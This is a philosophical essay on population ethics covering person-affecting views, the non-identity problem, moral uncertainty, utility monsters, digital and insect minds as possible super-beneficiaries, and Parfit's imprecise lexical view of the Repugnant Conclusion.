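Many people would reject this exercise because they don't think creating happy people makes the world better. Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Views like this are called person-affecting. Since nobody in the three populations exists yet, someone who accepts the slogan can say we have no reason to create any of them.

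The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite as a recent defender of this idea, compares it with promising. A man who has promised to meet his sister at noon has a strong reason to be there, but he has no reason to make promises just so that he can keep them. Similarly, we may have a strong reason to make sure that if someone exists, her life goes well, without having any reason to make her exist.

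The slogan is hard to turn into a theory that ranks outcomes. One attempt, presentism, counts only the well-being of people who exist now. Greaves points out that on this view it makes no difference whether future people have blissful or hellish lives. Ten future superhuman minds with a well-being of 10,000 each would be no better than ten at −10,000.

Another attempt, necessitarianism, counts only the well-being of people who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose an engineer can build a certain mind with a well-being of 800, build the same mind with a well-being of 10,000, or build nothing. Since the mind might never exist, its well-being doesn't count, and the two lives are equally good. If the engineer can no longer choose to build nothing, the mind will exist either way, and the life at 10,000 is better. Oddly, the comparison between the two lives depends on whether building nothing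 is an option.

Another possible theory is that we should minimise harm, where someone's harm is how far her life falls short of the best life she could have had. If the engineer chooses 800, the mind suffers a harm of 9,200, which seems sensible. But choosing 9,999 would still involve a harm of 1, while building nothing would harm nobody. We would then have a reason not to create an ecstatic mind just because it could have been slightly more ecstatic. This problem would arise constantly for designed minds, because an engineer can nearly always improve a design.

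### The non-identity problem

Suppose a company could build a mind this year with a welfare level of 100, or wait a year and build a different mind with a welfare level of 10,000. Most people would think it worse not to wait. Yet neither mind could complain, because the first would have a good life and would otherwise never have existed, and the second would never exist. So if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody, building the first mind is no worse than waiting.

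Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it also applies beyond artificial minds. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict person-affecting view therefore gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They also note that the view protects humanity from superhuman minds less than one might expect. On this view, harm to people alive now is a reason not to create such minds. But much later harm would fall on people who wouldn't have been born without those minds, so it wouldn't make them worse off.

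The company's mistake seems to be that it created the worse-off mind, not that it failed to create enough happiness. Someone can therefore agree with Narveson that nobody has any reason to create minds, and still believe that anyone who does create one should choose the better-off mind when both cost the same.

John Broome found that these beliefs are hard to combine. If creating a mind at 800 and creating it at 10,000 are each exactly as good as creating nobody, then a life at 800 is exactly as good as a life at 10,000. Someone who wants to keep both beliefs has to say that creating the mind is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as creating nobody. People can judge ordinary choices in the same way. A student might think that neither medicine nor law would be a better career for her, and still think so after hearing that lawyers earn slightly more than she had realised.

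Even then, "create the better-off ones" is clear only when both groups are the same size. If the choice is between a hundred humans and ten superhuman minds, each with a well-being of 800, the superhuman minds are individually better off, but the humans have more well-being in total.

### Parfit's wide principles

Parfit came to think that a person-affecting view could solve the non-identity problem if it counted being created with a good life as a benefit. Such a life is good for the person who has it, though not better for her than never existing, since she wouldn't have been there to be worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek call principles like this "wide", while "narrow" principles count only benefits that leave someone better off than she would otherwise have been. On a wide principle, the company should have waited, because it would then have given someone a much larger benefit. But a wide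 principle also gives us a reason to create happy people, which Narveson denied.

The simplest wide principle adds up all the benefits, so it still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In a paper published after his death, Parfit suggested that an outcome can benefit people more either by giving more to people *together* or by giving more to *each* person. In the original example, the superhuman minds get more benefit in both ways. If the superhuman minds are instead at 800, the humans get 1.25 times as much benefit together, but each superhuman mind gets eight times as much as each human. Parfit thought that much greater benefits to each could outweigh slightly greater benefits together, which suggests that he would have preferred the superhuman minds.

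Parfit believed that his Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle avoided the Repugnant Conclusion. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The larger group gets 100 times as much benefit together, but each person in the smaller group gets 1,000 times as much, and Parfit judged the smaller group better. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle fails to avoid the conclusion. The problem is that the figure of 1,000 stays the same however many people we add to the larger group, while that group's total benefit keeps growing. With 100 trillion people, it would get 100,000 times as much benefit together as the smaller group. Parfit also thought that much greater benefits to all could outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, so if the comparison depends on these ratios, a large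 enough population at level 1 must be better.

Parfit proposed a different solution, a lexical view on which no number of much less good lives could be better than enough excellent ones.

### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

Most people who agree with Narveson about happy lives still think there is a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be constant agony. Philosophers call this combination of views the procreation asymmetry. The comparison with promises supports it, because someone who has no reason to make promises still has a reason not to make one they will break.

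The asymmetry matters a lot when creating a mind is risky. Suppose a new design has a 95% chance of producing a life with welfare of 10,000 and a 5% chance of producing one with welfare of −10,000. The expected value is 0.95 × 10,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 9,000, so on the total view creating the mind is an excellent gamble. If only bad lives count, the expected value is −500, and nobody should build the mind unless doing so helps someone else.

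Making the design safer doesn't change this verdict, because even a one-in-a-million chance of misery would make the expected value slightly negative. By the same reasoning, having any human child has negative expected value, which makes this strict version of the asymmetry hard to accept. A more moderate version could let a mind's chance of a good life compensate for its own risk of a bad one. But if an engineer builds a thousand such minds, each with an independent 5% chance of misery, about fifty will be miserable, and the happiness of the other 950 won't compensate those fifty.

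Shulman and Bostrom describe another asymmetric view, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happiness but must make sure that the future as a whole isn't bad. If other beings were going to suffer a total of −1,000,000, a hundred superhuman minds at 10,000 each would offset it, while it would take ten thousand excellent human lives to do the same. On this view, there could be a strong reason to create some superhuman minds, but it would no longer apply once the balance was positive.

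### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Each of these theories has consequences that are hard to believe, so it would be unreasonable to be certain of any of them. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, ask how someone should choose while uncertain. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, but gives it only a 10% chance of being true, she might do something that she is 90% sure is much worse than the alternative.

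Greaves and Ord mostly explore a different approach, which treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each option, a person multiplies the value each theory assigns to it by her confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. A theory she thinks is probably false can still affect her choice if it implies that a great deal is at stake, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen because a fire would cost them so much.

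If she is 90% confident in the total view and 10% confident in a critical level of 50, and an extra unit of well-being matters equally on both, the simple minds have an expected value of 0.9 × 200,000 − 0.1 × 9,800,000 = −800,000. The expected value is 99,950 for the superhuman minds and 9,500 for the humans. Greaves and Ord show that mixing the two views is always equivalent to a single critical-level view whose level is the weighted average, in this case 5. Just over 1% confidence in the critical level of 50 is enough to rank the superhuman minds above the simple ones.

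Large numbers matter even more when she is unsure between the total view and a person-affecting one. Greaves and Ord imagine that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and half its quality of life. To start the project, people alive at the time would have to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. That sacrifice makes the project bad on a person-affecting view, but on the total view the project is good by an amount 100 million times as great. So even someone who thought the total view had only a one in a million chance of being true should support it.

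This happens because the sacrifice stays the same size while the value of the new lives keeps growing with their number. Asymmetric views are harder to outweigh because, as Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, they also place no limit on what is at stake. With the risky design, each mind is worth 9,000 on the total view and −500 if only bad lives count. Building is the better choice if she gives the total view more than about a 5% chance of being right, and this threshold is the same for one mind or a trillion.

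All these calculations require a common scale for different theories, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Multiplying every average by a million wouldn't change how the average view ranks anything, but it would make that view count a million times as much in the calculation. The planet example assumes that a unit of well-being for someone who already exists has the same value on both theories. Other philosophers would adjust the scales to give each theory roughly equal influence, and Greaves and Ord find that this makes it much harder for the total view to outweigh the others.

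Greaves and Ord also accept that their results might be a reason to reject the whole approach. If the population is large enough, even a minute confidence in the total view or a critical-level view can commit someone to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. They compare this to a mugger who has no weapon but promises to use secret powers to reward anyone who hands over a wallet with something enormously valuable. However unlikely his story is, he can always promise more, yet paying him still seems foolish. But they don't think this shows that we should stop insuring our houses, and they regard the planet case as more like insurance, since nobody should be nearly certain that the total view is false.

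Shulman and Bostrom apply the same uncertainty to creating super-beneficiaries. Some ways of handling this uncertainty might imply that all resources should go to creating them, even if this probably isn't the best use. They find it more plausible that at least some resources should be set aside for existing humans, even if spending everything on the new minds would probably be better.

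## Is it better to create a few great minds or many small ones?

In the last section's table, superhuman minds got ten times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans did, and simple minds got twice as much as superhuman minds. Those numbers were invented, so on the total view, which minds someone should create depends on how well-being actually grows as a mind gets bigger. If it grows fast enough, the best use of a budget might be to create one enormous mind. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that the mere possibility of such a being was an embarrassment for utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being.

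### Nozick's monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains enormously more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Say a meal would give a hungry person 5 units of well-being and the monster 5,000. A utilitarian should give the meal to the monster. If the monster keeps gaining this much from each meal, it ends up with all the food while everyone else starves. Nozick found it unacceptable that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

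One could object that this asks too much of people, or takes things they have a right to. Chappell sets these objections aside in *Negative Utility Monsters* because one can raise them against utilitarianism without a monster. The remaining worry, that one individual's interests could outweigh everyone else's, is also the one that matters for creating minds. If neither the monster nor the other people exist yet, nobody has to starve, but on the total view, creating one ecstatic monster might still be better than creating a world full of happy people.

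### Parfit's reply

Parfit thought the utility monster was a bad test of the total view because we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. For the monster to outweigh all of humanity, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's, and we can't imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way".

Parfit thought the muzak-and-potatoes population was a better test. It is another utility monster, since the total view implies that resources should go to it rather than to a smaller number of people with excellent lives. But its huge sum of happiness comes from the number of lives, not from the quality of one. We can imagine a single drab life, and then we only have to imagine very many of them. It doesn't matter for his purposes that nobody could produce this population.

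Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, argues that Parfit misunderstood what makes someone a utility monster. Whether someone is one depends on how much each extra resource adds to her well-being, and her life needn't be good at all. Suppose Ann and Bo share 101 slices of cake. Bo's well-being is the square root of the number of slices he gets, and Ann's is ten times the square root of hers. Their total well-being is greatest when Ann gets 100 slices and Bo gets one, which gives her a well-being of 100 and him a well-being of 1. Now suppose an illness lowers Ann's well-being by 200 however much she eats. Her well-being is then −100, far below Bo's, but the same division still gives the greatest total, because each slice adds as much to her well-being as before.

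This is a good point, but it only partly defends Nozick's example. If eight billion people each lose 10 units, the monster has to gain more than 80 billion. It could gain that much without ending up happy, but only if it started in misery as extreme as the happiness Parfit couldn't imagine. Ponthiere accepts that one long-lived person couldn't realistically be a utility monster. He instead proposes a "collective utility monster", a large group of people who live much longer than everyone else and so get more out of resources.

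Chappell thinks extreme misery is easier to make sense of than extreme happiness. He imagines an immortal being who suffers terribly at every moment. There seems to be no limit to how bad such a life can be in total. Suppose the resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, it seems right to give him all of them. So we don't always mind when one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

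Chappell suggests that Nozick's monster seems so much worse because happiness may have an upper limit, so when we try to picture the monster, we instead picture someone who becomes slightly happier while everyone else starves. Alternatively, we may think that benefits matter more the worse off someone is, a view called prioritarianism. Applied to new minds, this view counts against very great ones because it discounts each further gain in their well-being.

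### Understanding a life without imagining it

Shulman and Bostrom reply to Parfit that minds could exceed ours in several ways at once, so no single quality has to be a million times greater. Suppose a digital mind thinks 4,000 times as fast as a human, runs for ten times as many calendar years, gets five times as much pleasure from each day because it never grows bored, and has a wider hedonic range that makes its pleasures five times as intense. Over its lifetime it would have a million times as much pleasure as a human (4,000 × 10 × 5 × 5).

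*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts low running costs and rapid copying as ways digital minds could be more efficient at turning resources into well-being, though these produce more minds instead of better ones. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that having more minds isn't a form of efficiency. A billion minds may have more well-being than a million because they use more resources. When resources are fixed, copying helps only if each copy uses few of them.

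Most of the factor of a million comes from extra time, and Chappell doubts that a life's value grows in proportion to its length. He compares a guaranteed fifty more good years with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of a hundred good years and a 50% chance of instant death. If a hundred years were worth twice as much as fifty, the two options would be equally good, but he thinks it would be irrational to take the gamble. He explains that much of our well-being depends on a few central projects that fit into a normal lifespan, so further years add little.

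This may be true of us, but it depends on what our projects are. A mind whose main project took ten thousand years would lose as much by stopping after eighty as we would by dying in childhood. A hedonist would say that good years add up whatever our projects are, but then she has to accept that a long enough drab life would be better than Parfit's Century of Ecstasy. The economist Tyler Cowen called this kind of result the Methuselah Paradox.

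We can't imagine the million-fold life from the inside, but nobody can picture a hundred trillion people eating potatoes either. We picture one of them and accept the number. If that is good enough for Parfit's population, we can also picture one wonderful day and accept that a mind has a hundred million of them. Similarly, nobody can picture the distance to the nearest star, but astronomers can say how many times further away it is than the Sun.

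More intense pleasures and new kinds of good are harder to imagine, because we have no experience of our own to start from. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that the utility monster's life might be as far above our best lives as ours are above those of barely conscious creatures, such as oysters. An oyster's inability to imagine a human life doesn't make human lives any less good. Our failure to imagine the monster's life is likewise no evidence that it would lack value, but it is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the case, including any intuition that the monster's life would be worth a million of ours. Someone who believes it would be worth that much needs a theory of well-being and an argument that the relevant goods can be added together.

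### How well-being might grow with size

Shulman and Bostrom consider minds ranging from ones like an insect's to ones with more computing power than all of humanity. Bigger minds require more resources and presumably have more well-being, so the question is which of the two grows faster as minds get bigger.

Suppose a mind that costs *c* has a well-being of *c* to the power *k*. If someone divides a budget *R* equally between *n* minds, each costs *R*/*n* and has a well-being of (*R*/*n*)^*k*. Multiplying by *n* gives the total:

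*R*^*k* × *n*^(1 − *k*)

The budget is fixed, so only the second part changes with the number of minds. If *k* is below 1, the total rises as *n* rises. If *k* is above 1, it falls. With a budget of 10,000, the totals are:

| Number of minds | Cost of each | Total if *k* = 0.5 | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
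| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A modest change in *k* therefore reverses the answer. At 0.5, ten thousand small minds together have a hundred times as much well-being as one great mind, and at 1.5 the great mind has a hundred times as much. On the average view, the single mind is better in all three cases, because it has the highest well-being of any mind in the table.

The table also stops at an arbitrary place. If *k* is 0.5, a million minds using 0.01 units of resources each would have a total of 100,000, ten times as much as the ten thousand minds. The total keeps growing until the minds are too simple to feel anything.

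### Happy insects

Sebo (2023) extends this reasoning to insects in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. If we had to choose between creating humans and creating ants, and the ants would have more total pleasure, utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants, other things equal.

The Repugnant Conclusion may seem worse than this, because we feel sorry for people who have only muzak and potatoes when they could have had much more, whereas a blissful insect isn't missing anything that an insect could have. Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* (2022) has an extreme example, the "yayfly", a gnat that can't eat because it has no mouth, but is engineered to spend its few adult hours in overwhelming joy.

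Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, compares yayflies with a human. Suppose a yayfly gets a millionth as much pleasure as a human gets in a lifetime of 100,000 days, and that keeping one human alive for a day costs as much as producing a hundred million yayflies. Even if there is only a 0.1% chance that yayflies feel anything, the expected pleasure over those 100,000 days is 0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes. (The post gives the answer as a thousand, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

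A millionth of 100,000 days is about two and a half hours, which is roughly how long an adult yayfly lives, so the calculation assumes that a gnat feels about as much pleasure per hour as an average human. If pleasure per hour is instead proportional to the number of neurons, the expected pleasure falls to less than 2% of the pleasure in one human lifetime, assuming that a yayfly has about 140,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and a human has 86 billion.

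It is also doubtful that yayflies would need fewer resources than humans. Schwitzgebel notes that a hundred million yayflies would weigh about as much as one large human, but the human's body lasts for decades and the yayflies would need replacing every day. Producing 100 kg of insects takes at least 100 kg of food and water, perhaps twenty times what a person consumes in a day.

But 0.1% may be far too low a chance of sentience, the capacity for feelings that are good or bad. In Vox's interview *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), Sebo puts the chance for insects at 20–40%. He looks for features that go with feelings in humans, such as pathways that carry signals of injury to the brain. Some insects have these pathways, and some become more sensitive after an injury. Bumblebees also play with small wooden balls. He regards all this as evidence, not proof. With his figure and the neuron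 counts, the yayflies would beat the human by a factor of three to seven, but accounting for the extra food would put the human ahead again.

The same reasoning can extend to even smaller creatures, such as nematodes, worms with about 300 neurons. Sebo calls the most extreme version "Pascal's bugging", where a vast number of microbes takes priority even though the chance that they feel anything is minute. How small we should go depends on how quickly the chance of sentience falls as minds shrink. If *k* is 0.5, a mind that needs a hundredth of the resources of a larger one produces ten times as much well-being per unit of resources, so it is the better choice unless it is less than a tenth as likely to be sentient.

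Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the repugnant conclusion in theory, since bias and a poor feel for large numbers would make us reject it even if it were true. In practice, he would keep humans around for now, because we know little about how to make insects happy, many insects die soon after hatching, and humans may be needed to create good lives of any kind in the distant future. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) disagree about how to respond to such arguments. One is tempted to give humanity less priority, while the other would rather revise whatever principles imply that we should.

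### Is there any reason to expect human-sized minds to be best?

The calculation so far favours either the smallest minds or the largest, but it leaves out the resources that every mind, whatever its size, may need just to exist, such as a body, repairs and protection. Parfit similarly points out that people consume a lot just to reach the zero level.

If a mind uses *c* units of resources, including *F* units of overhead, its well-being is (*c* − *F*)^*k*. With *R* units, we can support *R*/*c* of these minds, so their total well-being is *R* × (*c* − *F*)^*k* / *c*. When *k* is below 1, this total is greatest at *c* = *F*/(1 − *k*). With an overhead of 10 and *k* = 0.5, the best size is 20 units, and 10,000 units support 500 minds with a total well-being of about 1,580. If each mind uses 11 units, the total is only 909 because nearly all the units go to overhead. The total is also 909 if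 each mind uses 110 units, because each additional unit adds less well-being as a mind grows.

A medium-sized mind can therefore be best, but the best size would match ours only by coincidence. If *k* were 0.9, the best size would be 100, and if *k* were 0.99, it would be 1,000. Halving the overhead also halves the best size, and the overhead of a digital mind has little to do with the cost of feeding and housing a human.

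A better reason to expect human-sized minds to be best is that well-being might have a ceiling near the human level. Suppose *k* is 1.5 until a mind uses 400 units of resources, which give it a well-being of 8,000, and any further resources add nothing. Twenty-five such minds have a total well-being of 200,000, while a single mind that uses the whole budget has only 8,000. The best mind is then the one that reaches the ceiling with the fewest resources, which would be a human-sized mind if humans reach it and no smaller mind does.

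Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the relationship changed exactly at the size of human minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are similarly suspicious of the claim that only humans are above the threshold that matters most for moral priority.

Shulman and Bostrom allow that the coincidence would be less surprising if the concept of well-being is anchored in human life. We learned what a good life is from human examples, and perhaps the concept doesn't extend far beyond them. Whether this explains the coincidence depends on how the concept is anchored. The French defined the metre by the size of the Earth, but many things are longer than the Earth. A healthy body temperature is defined by what suits a human body, so it makes no sense to call someone at 60°C healthier than the rest of us. For a hedonist, well-being is more like length, since nothing about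 pleasure requires it to stop at our level. A human-nature perfectionist can more easily treat it like temperature, but then it isn't clear that she can compare humans with other kinds of mind at all.

Even if human brains were the best size, they wouldn't have the best design. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as conscious as anyone else. An engineer who wanted to produce well-being efficiently could leave out this visual processing and get a mind that needs fewer resources but has the same capacity for joy.

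### What is known about well-being and the size of a mind

Nobody knows what *k* is. Sebo assumes that animals with bigger brains tend to have a greater capacity for well-being, because it seems plausible that more complex systems for pleasure and pain can produce more of both. But he doubts that the capacity depends simply on the number of neurons.

If capacity for well-being were proportional to neuron count, humans would already have only a small share of the world's total. Sebo cites an informal estimate that there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, mostly in small arthropods, fish and nematodes. Eight billion humans have about 7 × 10²⁰, less than 1% of these.

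Some views make size matter even less. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo takes seriously in his later book *The Moral Circle* (2025) the idea that the best possible elephant life is worth no more than the best possible ant life. This sets *k* at zero, so a population's potential well-being depends only on its number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a much less extreme assumption, that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences. With about 10¹⁹ insects alive, their total capacity would still be over a thousand times humanity's.

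Theories of consciousness don't settle the matter, because they mostly concern which systems are conscious, not how much each can feel. Some researchers think consciousness depends on structures in the midbrain, and others think it depends on how parts of the brain are connected. If the amount of feeling depended on the number of *possible* connections, doubling the number of parts would roughly quadruple it, and *k* could be as high as 2. But real connections take up space and use energy, and nobody has shown that adding them makes joy any greater. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to run on a computer seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious. If these theories are right, the smallest minds would need very few resources, but we still wouldn't know how much they feel.

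Researchers can study whether an insect has feelings by looking at how it treats a wound. To estimate *k*, they would also need to compare the strength of its feelings with ours, and there is no accepted way to do that. Someone choosing between a few great minds and many small ones would therefore have to guess *k*. In the table, raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the value of one great mind by ten thousand, while the value of the ten thousand small ones stays the same.

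## How does Parfit's perfectionism rank populations?

The choice between great minds and small ones seemed to depend on an unknown number, *k*, because on the total view, enough small amounts of well-being outweigh any large amount. Parfit thought some losses of quality outweigh any gain in numbers. If he was right, enough excellent human lives would be better than any number of simple minds, whatever *k* is.

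### From one life to many

In his 1986 essay, Parfit begins with his own future, in which he would prefer the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from those of a pig. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, replied that any difference in quality between pleasures must really be a difference in quantity. If a day of ecstasy is worth a million drab days, the Drab Eternity overtakes the century after a hundred million years. To keep his preference, Parfit has to deny that any finite number of drab days is worth as much as a day of ecstasy.

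Cardinal Newman had made a similar claim about bad things. He thought that pain and sin were both bad, but that one venial sin (a minor one, such as a small lie) would be worse than extreme agony for all mankind. Parfit didn't endorse this ranking, but he wanted to know whether some good things could rank above others in a similar way.

Someone could agree with Parfit about Parfit's own future and still accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit would be giving up the drab days for something he likes better, whereas the members of the muzak-and-potatoes population would get nothing instead if nobody created them. So Parfit needed a separate argument about populations.

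### Losing Mozart

Parfit found the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept because people in the huge population, which he called Z, have lives that are barely worth living, and because most of the good things in life have disappeared from the world. To separate these reasons, he imagined a version of Z in which everyone has one of the best experiences or activities once, and otherwise has only muzak and potatoes. He still found it hard to believe that this would be better than ten billion excellent lives, but he found it less repugnant. So he objected partly to the loss of the best things in life.

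Parfit used this to answer an argument that reaches Z in small steps. Imagine that humans have settled thousands of planets, too far apart to help one another. The best-off people are at level 105, and many other groups of the same size are at 45. In each step, the best-off people fall by about one level while one of the other groups gains far more. Each step seems to be an improvement. Other steps, taken between rounds of these transfers, make everyone better off and add more people with lives worth living. After enough rounds, the result is Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

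Parfit saw little hope of rejecting the steps that make everyone better off, so he looked for a transfer to reject. Suppose the first transfer involves the loss of Mozart's music, the next involves the loss of Haydn's, and later ones destroy Venice and then Verona. A perfectionist can reject the first transfer by arguing that losing Mozart makes the world worse even though people gain overall. The best-off people needn't lose much themselves, since many extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for the loss of Mozart.

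This objection works only near the start. Towards the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody should deny people great benefits to keep that.

### Why Parfit rejects Elitism

One could also object to the transfers by accepting Elitism, the view that the condition of the best-off people matters most. This is the opposite of John Rawls's view that the condition of the worst-off matters most. Parfit rejects Elitism as morally monstrous, but doesn't think perfectionism is monstrous.

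Suppose an orchestra moves from a rich city to a poor one. An Elitist might object because the rich lose their concerts. A perfectionist wouldn't, because the music is as good as before. But if the last people who could play Mozart were poor, and they gave up music for work that greatly benefited the rich, the perfectionist would object and the Elitist wouldn't.

In 2016, Parfit also distinguished the quality of a life from the amount of well-being in it. Someone who dies at forty may have had friendships and work as good as anyone's, but less of both than someone who lives to ninety. A perfectionist can care about how good these things are without caring most about the people who have the most well-being.

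But Parfit had doubts about perfectionism too. There is a fairly smooth range of music between Mozart and muzak, so they may not differ in kind as sin and pain do. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on. It is hard to see why no amount of slightly worse music could make up for the loss of the best. Parfit also thought it wrong to rank preventing great suffering wholly below creating great art. He wrote that perfectionism at times seemed "crazy" to him, but asked how we could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without it. Someone willing to accept that conclusion has little reason here to adopt perfectionism.

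### A ranking without numbers

Thirty years later, Parfit tried to answer the problem of the smooth range. He assumed that anyone's existence is good in itself if her life is worth living, and that, in contrast to number-dampened views, the value of each extra life never diminishes. He added the Imprecise Lexical View, which holds that enough people with excellent lives would be better than any number of people whose lives, though worth living, were in certain ways much less good.

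Parfit's view may look contradictory, because if each drab life adds 1 and the excellent lives are together worth a million, then a million and one drab lives are worth more than the excellent ones. Parfit replies that this shows only that we can't represent the view with positions on a single scale, and that we have no reason to assume truths about value must fit on one.

Such a ranking can be consistent. *Repugnance and Perfection* (Venkatesh 2020) describes a theory by Teruji Thomas that gives each life two numbers. The population with the higher total of first numbers ranks higher, and the totals of the second numbers are used only to break ties. If an excellent life is (1, 100) and a drab one is (0, 1), a thousand excellent lives total (1,000, 100,000) and rank above a trillion drab lives, which total (0, 1,000,000,000,000). This holds even though adding a drab life always makes a population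 better. W. D. Ross's early ranking of virtue above pleasure has the same structure.

But this theory needs a sharp line between lives whose first number is 0 and lives whose first number is higher. One life just above the line would be better than a trillion lives just below it, even if each of those were almost exactly as good. Thomas himself doubts that there is such a line. Parfit wanted excellent lives to be lexically better than drab ones without a sharp line between them, which is why he needed imprecision.

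### Why "not worse than" isn't transitive

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equal when neither is better, but a slight improvement in one need not make it the better of the two. For example, it is hard to say that either Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. But they don't seem exactly equal, because then one more great cantata would have made Bach the greater genius, and surely it wouldn't have. Parfit doesn't think this imprecision comes from vague words or a lack of information. Even if we knew everything about five minutes of ecstasy and ten hours of amusement, we wouldn't find that one was exactly 7.6 times better than the other.

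Imprecise equality behaves differently from exact equality. Consider three careers:

- Being a fairly successful writer would not be worse than being a doctor.
- Being a doctor would not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer.
- Being a fairly successful writer *would* be worse than being a slightly more successful one.

So "not worse than" isn't transitive. It can hold between each career and the next without holding between the first and the last. "Better than" is still transitive, so if one career is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

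### The Continuum Argument

Suppose many people live at level 100. According to the Continuum Argument, it would be better if a much larger number of people lived at 99 instead. An even larger number at 98 would be better still, and so on down to level 1. Since "better than" is transitive, the enormous population at level 1 would be better than the original one, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

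Parfit stops this descent by denying that a large enough gain in numbers can always outweigh a slight loss of quality. He thinks a larger population at 99 would be neither better nor worse than the original population at 100, and that the same is true of every later step. Since "not worse than" isn't transitive, the population at level 1 can still be worse than the population at 100. Parfit therefore doesn't have to pick a step, say from 57 to 56, and make the hard-to-believe claim that no number of people at 56 could make up for the lost point.

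Imprecision also answers Parfit's old worry about music and other goods that vary smoothly. Lives at level 100 might be imprecisely equal in value to lives at 95, but they are lexically better than lives at 40. For some levels between 95 and 40, it would be indeterminate which of these relations holds. So there needn't be an enormous gap in value between any two neighbouring levels.

Parfit must accept an odd claim about small losses. If a population of ten trillion at 99.9 is better than one of ten billion at 100, and the same is true of every similar step, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. To avoid it, he must hold that every possible route down includes at least one step, however small, where no increase in numbers would make things better.

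Parfit thinks an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He adds that we should be suspicious of arguments in which we consider one small step at a time, since many acts with slight effects can together do great harm, as when we overheat the atmosphere. How convincing this is depends on how repugnant one finds the conclusion. Jeff Sebo, who thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory, could use the same test to reject Parfit's claims about imprecision.

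### Who lives in the drab world?

There are several ways for a life to be barely worth living. Parfit describes three versions of Z:

- In Short-Lived Z, people live only as long as some flowers bloom, but their lives are wonderful while they last.
- In Roller-Coaster Z, people live as long as those with excellent lives and have equally good things in their lives, but they also have so much that is bad that their lives are barely worth living.
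- In Drab Z, nothing in anyone's life is bad, but very little is good.

Parfit found the conclusion much less repugnant when applied to Short-Lived Z, because some of the best things in life would still exist. He didn't discuss Roller-Coaster Z further, and his main argument is about Drab Z.

Parfit fills Drab Z with beings much simpler than us, whose slight pleasures might be like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. Muzak and potatoes describe Drab Z poorly because people like us would respond differently to having nothing else. Some of us would compose long poems in our heads or think about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement, and our lives might be fairly good. Others would find such a life worse than nothing.

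This makes the example clearer, but it also removes one reason for finding Z repugnant, because the lizards aren't deprived. If a world of lizards is worse than a world of excellent human lives, it must be for another reason.

### The Up Down Argument

Another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion compares three worlds. *N* can be any large number of people.

| World | Who lives there | Total well-being |
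|---|---|---|
| A | *N* people at 100 | 100*N* |
| Alpha | *N* people at 200, and a million times as many at 1 | 1,000,200*N* |
| Y | As many people as in Alpha, all at 2 | 2,000,002*N* |

Alpha seems better than A, because *N* people are twice as well off and everyone else has a life worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because the same number of people have almost twice as much well-being in total, shared equally. So Y must be better than A. This argument is harder to answer than the Continuum Argument because it doesn't assume that extra people with good lives make the world better, so even someone who agrees with Narveson that we should be neutral about making happy people has to answer it.

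Parfit accepts that Alpha is better than A. Alpha's inequality may be bad, but he thinks the other differences outweigh it. However, he thinks Y is worse than Alpha because of what Y would lack, even though its total well-being is greater and equally distributed. The best things in life would be very good for people at level 200, but at level 2 there would be no art or science, no deep love or friendship, no achievements such as bringing up children well, and no morally good people.

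Beings as simple as those in Drab Z can't be kind or honest, but they can't be cruel either, so Y may contain no wrongdoing. Parfit must think that a world without virtue lacks something important even if nobody in it does wrong. Hurka holds that loving a good thing is worth less than the thing itself, which would make it harder to give the loss of virtue so much weight.

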